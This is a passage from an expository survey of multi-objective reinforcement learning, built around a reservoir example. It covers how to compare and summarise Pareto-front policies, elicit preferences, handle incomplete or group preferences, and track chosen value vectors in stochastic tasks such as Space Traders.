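To compare behaviour, they record 50 runs of each policy and train a neural network to turn each run into a list of three numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers. They then average the numbers for each policy and check whether policies with similar scores also behave similarly. One of their two measures, trustworthiness, is

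T = 1 − 2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r(i,j) − k),

where N is the number of policies. The sum runs over pairs in which policy j is among the k closest to policy i in behaviour but not in scores, and r(i,j) is j's position when the policies are ranked by how close their scores are to i's. With k = 2, a policy that behaves much like i but is only tenth closest in scores adds a penalty of 8. The other measure, continuity, swaps the roles of scores and behaviour. Both equal 1 if every policy has the same close neighbours in both respects.

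| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Left-Right Deep Sea Treasure | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth Deep Sea Treasure | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Running robot, 80 policies | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopping robot, 160 policies | 0.945 | 0.951 |

In the two treasure tasks, the measures clearly separate the front where similar scores hide different behaviour from the one where they do not. The measures are also high for the hopping robot, but they are averages, so a few misleading pairs among 160 policies barely lower them. Mone and colleagues therefore also plot how far apart neighbouring policies are in scores and in behaviour, and look for pairs that are close only in scores. Policies 50 and 51 were such a pair. In videos, the robot throws its torso forward with large movements under policy 50, but stays more upright and moves smoothly under policy 51.

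The method can only suggest which pairs of policies to look at. For the running robot, the researchers couldn't easily see any difference between the two policies they picked to inspect. The network also adds noise. In the smooth treasure task, neighbouring policies should all be equally far apart in behaviour, but the measured distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. Someone still has to watch the videos and decide whether the difference matters. If it does, the engineer may have found a missing objective.

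### Summaries and explanations

Watching videos of 160 policies would take too long, so another approach is to group the policies and summarise each group. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, describe each policy by the five most important states it encounters in 50 runs. They measure the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a),

where Q(s,a) is the total reward the policy expects after taking action a, and the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. For a reservoir, a nearly full lake before a storm would probably rank high, because a mistake there is costly. A half-empty lake in a dry week would rank low.

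An evolutionary algorithm then looks for groups whose members are alike both in their scores and in these five states. It returns several groupings, some better on scores and others on behaviour. It clearly beat a standard clustering method on one of four test tasks, did slightly better on two and was marginally worse on the fourth.

In a case study of motorway driving, the set contained 12 policies, and the objectives were speed, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. All 12 avoided collisions well. In most comparisons, grouping the policies by scores matched grouping them by behaviour little better than chance. For example, three fast policies had similar scores, but only two overtook smoothly. The third kept a long distance from the car in front and overtook very cautiously, which the researchers warn can be dangerous on a real road.

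Osika and colleagues suggest showing people without technical training only one representative of each group. This saves time, but it can hide a good option. If the engineer sorts the reservoir's front into three groups by score, B and C end up together because they are the closest pair. If B represents the group, the town that judges by the lower score never sees C. Grouping by behaviour as well as scores may not prevent this, since B and C both hold water back in spring.

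An engineer can also try to explain why a policy makes the trade-off it does. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) cuts recordings of a policy into overlapping 20-step pieces and groups similar pieces. It then trains one copy of the policy on all the pieces and further copies that are each trained without one group. The change in scores indicates how much the missing behaviour contributes to each objective.

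One test used a simulated running robot, with equal weights on speed and energy saving. The copy trained on all the data scored 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for energy saving. Removing a group of short, slow hops from the training data raised speed to 2,387 and lowered energy saving to 1,813. Removing a group of long, fast strides instead lowered speed to 1,273 and raised energy saving to 2,360. Both results make sense, but removing a second group of fast strides raised speed to 2,206, the opposite of what one would expect from the explanation.

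The explanations also describe copies of the policies, which can differ from the originals. For a swimming robot with equal weights on its objectives, the copy trained on everything scored 23% lower than the original on the first objective. A council should therefore treat such an explanation as a hypothesis about the original policy.

None of these three methods has been tested with people who have to choose a policy. Mone and colleagues inspected the videos themselves, and Osika and colleagues left user studies to future work. The closest evidence comes from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which studied teams of agents and did not involve choosing a trade-off. In that study, 20 participants used two kinds of summary to answer questions about how the agents coordinated. They answered better with the new kind, but their ratings showed only a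 limited preference for it. Asking people which summary they like is therefore not a reliable way to find out which one helps them.

### Asking people to compare

Once the council has a manageable list of policies, it still has to choose one, and asking its members to score each policy is unlikely to work well. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue that people find it unnatural to put numbers on their preferences, and that the numbers change with mood. People find it easier to say which of two options is better, and their answers tend to be more consistent over time.

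The system uses these answers to build a Gaussian process, a model that gives every value vector an estimated utility and a margin of error. The model assumes that policies with similar scores have similar utility, so one answer provides information about many policies. After each answer, the system updates its estimates and presents the policy with the largest expected improvement over those seen so far. A policy can qualify because its estimated utility is high or because the estimate is very uncertain.

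The model allows for mistakes. It assumes that people compare u(v₁) + ε₁ with u(v₂) + ε₂, where each ε is a random error with standard deviation σ. The probability that they prefer the first option is then

P = Φ((u(v₁) − u(v₂)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the town that judges by the lower score, C is worth 6 and B is worth 5. With σ = 1, the town would pick C about 76% of the time.

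Zintgraf and colleagues compared several ways of asking people which policies they prefer. In pairwise comparison, people choose between two policies, then compare the one they chose with a new policy. The town might prefer B to D, then C to B, then C to A. These answers identify C as the favourite but don't show how A compares with B or D. In ranking, people insert each new policy into an ordered list, so the town's list would show the full order C, B, D, A. In clustering, people pick one favourite and sort the rest into good and bad.

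With simulated users and five objectives, ranking generally led to the best choices and pairwise comparison to the worst. When the users made larger errors, ranking was not significantly better than clustering, but both still beat pairwise comparison.

The difference disappeared in an online study where 50 people searched for a good job offer, given its salary, probation period and days of working from home. In one minute with each method, they answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 of the others, and the quality of the jobs they found was similar. Ranking was the most popular method and clustering the least, although participants most often felt that the system understood them when it used pairwise questions. However, they were following a written description of someone else's preferences, so the study measured how well people can search for a known goal, which is easier than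 working out what they want.

The system also shows people only numbers, so B and F would look almost the same. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) distinguishes methods that ask people to compare outcome vectors from later methods that ask them to compare policies or sets of trajectories. If the council compared trajectories, it could notice that the gates stay open for two nights under F, but each comparison would probably take longer.

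Showing several trajectories at once may save some of that time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts taught an agent by comparing pairs of trajectories in one 21-minute session and groups in another. All but one expressed more preferences with groups, although they found pairs easier to use. The sample was too small for statistical significance, and the experts were training one agent rather than choosing from a finished set.

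### Narrowing the set by limits

People can also narrow the set by stating what they need. Since a strict minimum rejects even near misses, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) uses both hard bounds, which the result must reach, and soft bounds, which the chooser would like it to reach.

Suppose the council sets a hard bound of 5 on flood safety and a soft bound of 7 on water supply. This rules out A and favors B. After seeing B, the council may decide that a safety score of 5 is too risky and raise the hard bound to 6. Only C and D remain. Neither reaches the soft bound, but C comes closer. The council now knows that gaining one point of safety means losing two points of water supply, and it can accept C or go back to B. It could change its limits after seeing their effects, so it did not have to know them in advance.

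In a test of the method, people picked magazine cover photos that balanced realism against vivid colour. As in the job study, they had to match a goal that somebody else had set, such as high realism. Such tests can show whether people find the controls easy to use, but not whether they would later regret their choice.

### Seventy-five ways to run the traffic lights

Zintgraf and colleagues also worked with the city of Amsterdam to try their system on a real problem. City staff use a simulator to test traffic control at critical junctions, but there are too many possible settings to try by hand. The researchers simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 settings, with ten runs for each. They scored the settings on eleven objectives, covering delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of road user. Removing the dominated settings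 left 75. The experts faced the same task as someone choosing from a coverage set, although their options were settings for control software rather than policies from reinforcement learning.

Two municipal experts searched the 75 settings, once with pairwise questions and once by ranking, and stopped each time when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First method | Pairwise | Ranking |
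| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time for pairwise (min:s) | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Time for ranking (min:s) | 1:43 | 6:14 |

Neither expert spent more than nine minutes in total on a choice that involved 825 scores. Both preferred ranking because it made the settings easier to compare, and both called the tool useful. They chose settings, but Zintgraf and colleagues do not report that the city used any of them. One of the researchers worked in the city's signal-control department, so the experts who gave this positive feedback were not completely independent of the research team.

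### How the presentation can change the choice

The two Amsterdam experts chose the same setting when they ranked the settings, but different ones when they answered pairwise questions, so at least one expert's choice changed with the method. This is direct evidence that presentation can affect the result, but it comes from only two people. The order of the methods may also have mattered, since both experts spent longer on whichever came first and may have learned from it. Or several settings may have been almost equally good, in which case the choice between them made little difference to the city.

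The experts also saw only part of the set. Even with 22 questions, expert 1 saw fewer than a third of the 75 settings, and ranking showed far fewer. The system chose which ones to show based on earlier answers and its assumption that settings with similar scores have similar utility. This made the tool quick, but an early mistake could prevent a good setting from being shown. A portfolio or a list of group representatives carries the same risk, and with those the chooser can't recover the missing policy by giving different answers.

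Nobody seems to have tested whether a preselected policy changes what people choose from a coverage set. The nearest evidence comes from simulations by Zintgraf and colleagues, in which the system first assumed that users cared equally about all objectives. This default helped for the first few questions, but keeping it throughout eventually left users worse off than having no default, so the researchers recommend switching it off after a few answers. In the reservoir example, equal weights would rank B first, which suits a council with w = 0.5 but not the town that wants C.

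The engineer can easily check for these effects by asking the same people again with a different method and starting policy, then comparing the two results if they disagree. Before the council makes its final decision, she can also show it the policies closest to its favourite, including any that the shortening removed. If the town has settled on B, these would include C.

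## What the final choice settles and what it leaves open

Suppose the council looks through A, B, C and D and picks B. The engineer can now load that policy for the season. It is less clear whether the council has also decided how much flood safety a unit of water is worth. If every choice applies a utility function, the council has made that decision, and the coverage set only delayed it. But the council may have picked B without ever managing to rank it against D, in which case its values are as incomplete as before.

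### Whether every pick applies a utility function

Roijers and colleagues assume that every pick does, even if the function stays hidden in the user's thinking.

A single choice from the Pareto front cannot show that the council's members lack a utility function, because every policy on the front is best under some increasing utility function. The members may be unable to state theirs, but people follow many rules they cannot state.

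Testing the premise takes more than one choice. Suppose the council cannot rank B against D, and the engineer then improves B slightly to get G, which scores (8.1, 5.1). If B and D had equal utility, G would have higher utility than D, and the council would choose G. If it still cannot decide between G and D, it did not regard B and D as equal. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), a philosophical paper on choosing when no option is best, describes an interpretation on which people treat unbeaten options as if they were equally good. That interpretation preserves the premise within a single table of options, but not across both choices. D would need the same utility as both B and G, while G would need a higher utility than B, and no assignment of numbers can meet both conditions.

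In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) argues that a person can choose reasonably without a complete ranking. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. In his example, a man can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, with nobody killed, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After thinking as hard as he can, the man may be unable to say that either rescue is at least as good as the other. He can still rank both threatened events against worse ones, such as the destruction of all Iraq, and he can reasonably prevent either. Sen calls incompleteness "assertive" if it survives all the reasoning available, and "tentative" if more information or thought might remove it. He thinks a maximal option is good enough in both cases, so Buridan's ass, which starved because it could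 not tell which of two haystacks was better, had good reason to eat from either.

*Optimization and Beyond* rejects this advice. Its main example is Sophie's Choice, in which a Nazi guard tells a mother that one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. Neither option is worse, so Sen's rule implies that she has a rationally justified choice, which the paper argues is implausible. The paper also gives a formal argument. If choosing from a list is not hard, and choosing between its selected options and a new option is not hard either, then adding the new option to the list should not make the choice hard. Under Sen's rule, choosing between two options is never hard, because at least one is always unbeaten. Any longer list can be built from a pair by adding one option at a time, so no choice would ever be hard.

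The argument is valid, but it defines a hard choice as one with no rationally justified answer. A choice can be terrible without being hard in that sense. If refusing to choose meant that both children died, saving either one would surely be justified. The reservoir is an easier case. If the town runs E until the council decides, B and C are both better than waiting, whether or not anyone can rank one above the other.

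The premise also faces the difficulty that choices can depend on which other options are available. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) describes a hypothetical person who cares little about charity but doesn't want to look selfish. The options are an even chance of $10 for themselves, a certain $6 for charity, and a one-in-four chance of $24 for charity. If the only alternative is the certain $6, they choose the gamble for themselves, since a taste for risk could explain it. If the only alternative is the $24 gamble, they make the same choice, since a dislike of risk could explain it. When all three are available, neither explanation works, so they may give to charity. No single ranking produces these choices. Utility could be allowed to depend on the whole list of options, but it would then no longer be a function of the value vector, and a coverage set guarantees nothing for such functions.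 There is also experimental evidence against a single ranking, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices under uncertainty that depart from both completeness and transitivity.

The engineer can hand over a Pareto front without resolving this dispute. As long as the council always prefers a dominating policy to the one it dominates, every policy the council considers unbeaten must be on the front. A convex coverage set can leave out such a policy.

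### A set of utility functions in place of one

Decision theorists can describe a partial ranking exactly, but not with a single utility function. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) rebuilt expected utility theory without assuming that people can compare every pair of options, an assumption he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He looked for a single function that agrees with every preference a person does have. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that maximising such a function always leads to a maximal option. But the function also ranks the pairs that the person left unranked, so it cannot show which other options the person might have accepted. Similarly, fixing w = 0.6 before training leads to B, which is a maximal option, but does not show that D might have been acceptable too.

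In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok replaced the single function with a set U:

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U,

where x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y. If some functions in U favour x and others favour y, the two are unranked. Evren compares a person with such preferences to a coalition that ranks one option above another only when no member objects.

Not every partial ranking has this form. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) study two conditions for expected utility functions. The first is independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes their order. The second is a continuity condition. They prove that these are enough when the options are lotteries over a finite list, such as the five reservoir policies, but not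 always enough when the list is infinite.

A town that goes by the lower of its two average scores violates independence. It prefers C to B, but it prefers an even mixture of B and D, which averages (5.5, 7), to an even mixture of C and D, which averages (4.5, 7.5). A town that takes the lower score in each season and then averages those scores keeps the original order, with 4.5 for the mixture with C and 4 for the mixture with B. The functions in U must satisfy independence, but they don't have to be weighted sums of the objectives.

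### Best under some weights, or beaten by no single rival

Suppose one council member has w = 0.3, another has w = 0.6, and the council treats every weight from 0.3 to 0.6 as open. Under the criterion proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, a policy is admissible if it is best for at least one of these weights. Under maximality, a policy need only have no single rival that is better for all of them. Because scores are linear in w, a policy that beats another at both ends of the range beats it at every weight in between.

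| Policy | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.6 | Admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 | 6.4 | No | No |
| B | 5.9 | 6.8 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 6.0 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| D | 7.2 | 5.4 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 4.7 | 4.4 | No | No |

B beats A and E throughout the range. C is never best, but it scores higher than B at w = 0.3 and higher than D at w = 0.6. If w can be anything from 0 to 1, the admissible policies (A, B and D) form the convex coverage set, and the maximal policies (A, B, C and D) form the Pareto front.

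Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) give a similar example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, with uncertain probabilities instead of uncertain weights. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it does not, and a third always pays 0.4. If the event's probability lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, all three are maximal, but the safe payment is not admissible. Someone who compares the bets by their lowest possible expected payment would still choose the safe payment, since the other two could each be worth as little as 0.25. In the reservoir example, the same rule favours C, whose lowest score is 6.0, compared with 5.9 for B.

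Levi's criterion gives a strong reason to reject C, because whatever weight the council eventually settles on, another policy will turn out to have been better. A defender of C can reply that nobody can name that policy in advance. Allowing mixtures of policies would end the argument, because some mixtures of B and D dominate C, and C would then fail both criteria. Schervish and colleagues show that the two criteria agree if every mixture is available and the set of probabilities includes its boundary, and the same mathematics applies to weights.

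If a town refuses mixtures, the argument against C works only if a weighted sum is the right kind of function. If U also includes the function that returns the lower of the two scores, C is best under that function and is therefore admissible.

### How little one pick reveals

If the council's utility function is a weighted sum, picking B shows that w is between 4/9 and 2/3, and no value of w would lead the council to pick C. Under the Tchebycheff function with ideal point (10, 9), picking B would instead show that w is between 0.5 and 0.8.

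If we assume nothing about the function, we can infer even less from the pick. Of the 40 complete rankings that respect dominance, 12 put B first, and weighted sums generate only four of those 12. If the council picked B without ranking the policies, it need not hold any of these rankings. Choosing w = 0.6 selects exactly one ranking, in which A comes second. If B proved unworkable, an engineer using that weight would switch to A, accepting a flood safety score of 1 that the council never approved.

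Choosing a policy therefore commits the council to less than choosing weights does, until someone infers weights from that choice and reuses them. Suppose the engineer takes the middle of the range of weights that favor B, about 0.56, and applies it to a second dam that offers either (9, 2) or (4, 7). The two options tie at w = 0.5, so she chooses (9, 2), which favors water. A council with w = 0.46 would also have picked B at the first dam, but it would want (4, 7) at the second. If the council had picked C, no weight would reproduce its choice. C loses by the least at w = 4/9, but B and D tie for best there.

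Some agents infer a user's preferences automatically. Vamplew and colleagues describe one, built by Harland and colleagues in 2023, that monitors the user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to a policy that fits the new model. This corrects mistakes quickly, but it also means that an estimate based on one reaction governs the agent's later actions.

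There is evidence that the weights people state can be inconsistent with the options they choose. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a 1988 study in which people considered two programmes for controlling beach pollution. Of the 104 people asked simply to choose, 48% picked one particular programme. Another 170 people did a matching task, filling in a missing figure to make two options equally good, and only 12% of their answers favoured that programme. Asking for a trade-off is close to asking for the weights w, so the weights people state may not predict the policy they would choose.

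An engineer who needs to know more can ask the council to mark every policy it would accept. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) uses a similar design, in which people may select several items from a menu. They lose some cash if they later switch to an item they had not selected, so they have a reason to select all their favourites and nothing else. In 2006, Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed another sign that people cannot compare two options, which is that they will pay a little to postpone the decision. If the council regarded B and D as equally good, it would gain nothing by waiting. But willingness to pay does not show which kind of incompleteness the council has, since the council may simply be hoping for better flood data.

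### When a group has to choose

A group can agree on a policy without agreeing on values. Council members with w = 0.5 and w = 0.65 both want B, so neither has to persuade the other about the weight. In Sen's political parallel, Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would probably have disagreed about the role of markets in an ideal society, but both could firmly support abolishing slavery.

When members want different policies, Vamplew and colleagues suggest consultation or a vote, but warn that this takes time and has the known problems of voting. A small council can illustrate one of these problems. The treasurer has w = 0.6, a riverside resident has w = 0.4, and the town's lawyer requires a flood safety score of at least 6 and, once that is met, wants as much water as possible.

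| Member | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Treasurer | B, A, C, D |
| Resident | D, B, C, A |
| Lawyer | C, D, B, A |

B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B, each by two votes to one. If the council votes on B against C and then puts the winner against D, D wins. If it starts with C against D, B wins, and if it starts with B against D, C wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three. This could not happen if all three members used weighted sums of these two objectives, because the favourite of the member with the middle w would then win every vote. On a cycle like this one, *Optimization and Beyond* would let the council treat B, C and D as equally good and choose any of them.

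The outcome of bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail. A standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over that fallback. Suppose the farmers are at w = 0.8, the residents are at w = 0.4, and the town keeps running E until they agree. The rule then picks B, which gives the farmers a gain of 3.2 and the residents 1.6, for a product of 5.12. C comes second with 2.52, and A and D each leave one side no better off than under E. But if the farmers control the gates and will run A without an agreement, they have no reason to bargain, because no policy gives them more than A does.

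Postponing the trade-off therefore moves the disagreement from the engineer to the council. The members argue over actual policies, and they can all agree to drop E. But the chair and whoever controls the fallback now have power over the result. A designer could avoid this dispute by fixing one utility function for everyone in advance, but Vamplew and colleagues expect that to be very difficult, and the function might represent only the average preference and neglect minorities.

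### Who may pick

Suppose the council deadlocks and asks the mayor to decide between B and D, but she cannot rank them either. In *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein cites the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, who say a person chooses only when differences in their preferences determine what they take. By that standard the mayor can only pick. Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that in the right circumstances picking is just as desirable as choosing.

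If neither policy is better, the engineer's pick would be no worse than the mayor's for the town's water or safety, so any advantage of the mayor's pick must come from who makes it. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) observes that people's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. Residents can question the mayor, press her to reverse the decision and vote her out, but they can't do any of this to an engineer whose choice of w is hidden in a reward function. A patient deciding between two treatments has an even stronger claim to choose than the mayor, since the patient alone will live with the side effects.

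This advantage disappears if the mayor has no real control. If she signs off on whichever policy the engineer's chart highlights, the engineer has made the choice and she has only taken responsibility for it. The advantage also weakens when the harms fall on people she does not answer to. A downstream village with no vote in the town gains nothing from her being elected. When each policy favours a different group, nobody outside her office can tell an arbitrary choice from a biased one. Drawing lots once between B and D would give farmers and residents an equal chance, and both groups could check that the draw was fair.

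The engineer may also know something relevant to the decision, such as that D's flood score is based on only two wet years. The incompleteness is then tentative, and she should tell the mayor before anyone picks. If she kept quiet and picked B herself, the city might end up with the same policy, but nobody else could check her reasoning.

Sophie's Choice is the hardest test of the idea that the person with the best claim to a decision should make it. The children's mother has that claim, yet forcing her to choose is part of the cruelty. Parents who face a dreadful medical decision may likewise want a doctor to make it for them. The right to choose should include the right to let someone else choose, which is different from having a designer decide without asking.

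## Carrying out the chosen policy and changing it midway

Suppose the council picks C and passes its scores, (6, 6), to the operator. She can't tell from the scores whether to hold water back in spring or release it. That doesn't matter if the engineer stored C as something the agent can run, such as a trained network or a list of actions. But White's dynamic programming and Pareto Q-learning store sets of value vectors, so the agent has to work out, step by step, which actions lead to the vector the council chose. Further problems arise if the council changes its mind partway through.

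### Tracking a vector

Choosing an undominated action at each step can still produce a dominated policy. In the two-decision season, when the lake is low, two summer plans are undominated, (2, 5) and (3, 1), but the second completes the dominated policy E. Van Moffaert and Nowé show the same problem on a grid, where a path of only locally undominated moves misses the Pareto front.

Their solution is to keep a running target. The agent starts with the chosen vector, finds an action whose set contains it, takes that action, and computes what remains to be earned:

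next target = (target − R(s,a)) / γ,

where R(s,a) is the average immediate reward. For C, without discounting, the target (6, 6) is in the set for holding water, so the operator holds. Holding earns (3, 0) on average, which leaves (3, 6), and that is the third summer plan.

Estimates rarely match the target exactly, so the agent takes the action whose estimate is closest to it. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried this on a grid where 5% of moves went in a random direction. Over about 100 runs, the average return moved steadily towards the target.

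### When chance decides the next state

Taking the closest match to the target can still go wrong. *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Roijers, Röpke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a target of (5, 5). The agent's only action earns no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to one of two states. One state offers (10, 0) or (4, 4), and the other offers (0, 10) or (4, 4). If the agent keeps (5, 5) as its target, it picks (4, 4) in both states because that is the closest match, but (5, 5) dominates (4, 4). To average (5, 5), it has to take (10, 0) in the first state and (0, 10) in the second.

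The agent therefore needs a separate target v(s′) for each possible next state s′, chosen so that

Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) = (target − R(s,a)) / γ.

This is a search problem, and the agent faces a new one at every step. If there are A actions with up to P vectors each and X possible next states, the agent has up to (AP)^X combinations to consider. With two actions, ten vectors for each and four next states, that is 160,000. With three actions, still ten vectors for each, and seven next states, it is about 22 billion.

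Roijers and colleagues compared two shortcuts on randomly generated tasks. The first, a local search, starts from a random combination of vectors and changes one at a time until the match stops improving, with ten restarts. The second is a small neural network, which can be trained on the combinations the planning algorithm already made while building its sets. The table shows how far the average over 200 runs fell short of the target on the worse objective.

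| Task | Network: shortfall | Search: shortfall | Network: time per run | Search: time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 states, 4 next states | 0.052 | 0 | 0.1 s | 15.2 s |
| 20 states, 7 next states | 0.041 | 0.317 | 0.1 s | 7.1 s |

Roijers and colleagues recommend the network, because nobody can tell in advance how many restarts the search will need. But they tracked only one vector in each task, so the results don't show how often the network makes large errors.

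Even perfect tracking delivers the chosen vector only on average. In the (5, 5) example, every run ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10). A town that judges each season by its lower score would get 0 every season, and would be better off with the (4, 4) that the tracking rule is designed to avoid.

### Space Traders

Many methods avoid tracking by fixing the utility function in advance. The agent then stores one vector for each action and takes the one that looks best in its current state. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows how this can fail, using a small task called Space Traders. A trader delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment, choosing one of three routes for each leg.

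| Route | Chance of success, either leg | Average time out | Average time back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The user wants the shortest average time among policies that succeed on at least 88% of trips. The best of the nine deterministic policies takes the direct route out and the indirect route back. It succeeds on 90% of trips, with an average time of 14.5, including trips that fail on the way out.

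An agent that chooses state by state does not find the policy the user wanted. At the far planet, teleporting does not meet the 88% requirement, and the direct route is quicker than the indirect one, so the agent plans to return direct. Going direct both ways succeeds only 81% of the time, so the outward leg has to be completely safe and the agent takes the indirect route out. The resulting policy also succeeds 90% of the time, but it takes 19.9, so the policy the user wanted dominates it.

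Applying the 88% test at the far planet as though every trip got there wrongly ignores the trips that fail on the way. An agent that took the direct route out has already run a 10% risk of failure, but its state at the planet doesn't show this. Remembering past rewards doesn't help, because the success reward is still zero whichever route the agent took.

A tracked target does provide the missing information. With time as a negative score, the chosen vector is (0.9, −14.5). The direct route out earns (0, −5.5) on average, which leaves (0.9, −9) for the rest of the trip. The agent reaches the planet on 90% of trips and earns nothing more on the others, so the remainder is divided by 0.9 to give a target of (1, −10) at the planet. Only the indirect route meets that target.

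Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati had found the same difficulty in planning, and Vamplew and colleagues reproduce their example. An action costing 1 leads to a common situation 80% of the time and a rare one 20% of the time. In the common situation, the agent follows a plan that costs 30 and succeeds 75% of the time. In the rare one, it can choose a plan that costs 50 and always succeeds or one that costs 10 and succeeds half the time. Suppose the user requires 60% success. If the agent applies that requirement to each situation separately, it must reject the 10-cost plan, and its average cost is 35. If it accepts that plan, it still succeeds 70% of the time overall, and its average cost falls to 27.

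If the user accepts mixtures, Space Traders has an even better option, which is to teleport out on 65% of trips, take the indirect route out on the rest, and always return by the indirect route. This policy succeeds 90.25% of the time, with an average time of about 13.2.

### Four ways to learn the right policy

In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) tested four approaches on Space Traders. They trained each approach 20 times, with 20,000 trips per run.

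The baseline was the standard method, which tracks the average rewards earned so far. The second approach gave a reward of −1 for failed trips so that the agent's memory would reflect the risk taken on the way out. The third, MOSS, kept statistics on how often trips reached each state and what those that did not reach it earned. The fourth made the agent commit to one of the nine complete policies before setting off.

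| Approach | Runs that found the best policy | In a modified version of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0 of 20 | – |
| Penalty for failed trips | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 with an extra stop on the direct route out |
| MOSS | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 with times that favour going out indirect and returning direct |
| Committing to a whole policy | All but one run, across every version | Included in the previous column |

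The penalty no longer works when the route has an extra stop, because failure doesn't immediately follow the choice of route. MOSS fails because it gathers its statistics while the agent is still exploring. Exploratory moves make the far planet seem harder to reach than it would be under the final policy, so returning directly looks too risky.

Only commitment worked reliably, but it requires listing every policy, which is feasible only in very small tasks. Ding and colleagues also mention K-learning, a 2024 method that bases each decision on the whole history of the trip. It usually finds the right policy, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

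These counts come from runs in which the learning rate fell to zero, so late trips barely changed the estimates. With a constant learning rate, all four approaches were erratic. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), reports that they found the best policy in 1, 10, 15 and 14 of 20 runs respectively. Noise is especially harmful with the 88% cut-off because a tiny error can make an unacceptable policy look acceptable, whereas confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm under a weighted sum. In one run, a streak of lucky trips twice made going direct both ways appear to meet the cut-off.

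The problem arises only when the utility function is nonlinear, the user judges a policy by its average results, and the state an action leads to is partly random. In that case, Ding and colleagues suggest looking at methods that adjust the whole policy at once instead of choosing the best action in each state.

### Good seasons that add up badly

Choosing one step at a time can also go wrong when outcomes are not random. Suppose the council picks a policy every season, the seasons do not affect one another, and the scores are summed across seasons.

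| Choices | Total | Alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, C | (18, 18) | B, B, D | (19, 19) |
| A, D | (13, 10) | B, B | (16, 10) |

Every policy in the table is on the Pareto front for a single season, yet the alternative dominates the original choices in both rows. If we ignore order, the council can combine A, B, C and D over three seasons in 20 ways. Eight of these are each dominated by another combination: C three times, and all seven that include A along with C or D.

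A council that maximised the same weighted sum every season, with some weight on both objectives, would avoid this, because its choices would also maximise the weighted sum of the totals. It would choose A and then D only if the weights changed, for example from w = 0.7 to w = 0.4. Whether that is a mistake depends on why they changed. If a drought made water more valuable in the first season, the council should score each season by its own weights. A and D then score 7.3 + 6.6 = 13.9, compared with 7.1 + 6.2 = 13.3 for B twice, so switching was right. But if the weights changed only because someone else chaired the meeting, switching was a mistake, because the town lost three points of water and gained nothing on the other objective.

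Similarly, choosing C three times is a mistake only for a town that lets good seasons make up for bad ones.

Changing the policy within a season is riskier, because earlier decisions limit what is still possible. Suppose the council wants D, the operator releases water in spring, and the council then raises w to 0.9. With a low lake, (3, 1) is worth 2.8 and (2, 5) only 2.3, so the operator switches to (3, 1). The town ends up with E, the policy everyone had agreed to discard, even though each decision was the best one available under the weights at the time.

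### Weights that change during learning

In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) study agents whose weights change while they are still learning, for instance because fuel prices rise. Such agents may not have time to compute a coverage set first. In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli proposed keeping old policies and, after each change, resuming learning from the one that scored best under the new weights. Abels and colleagues wanted a method that also works when the agent receives only images as input.

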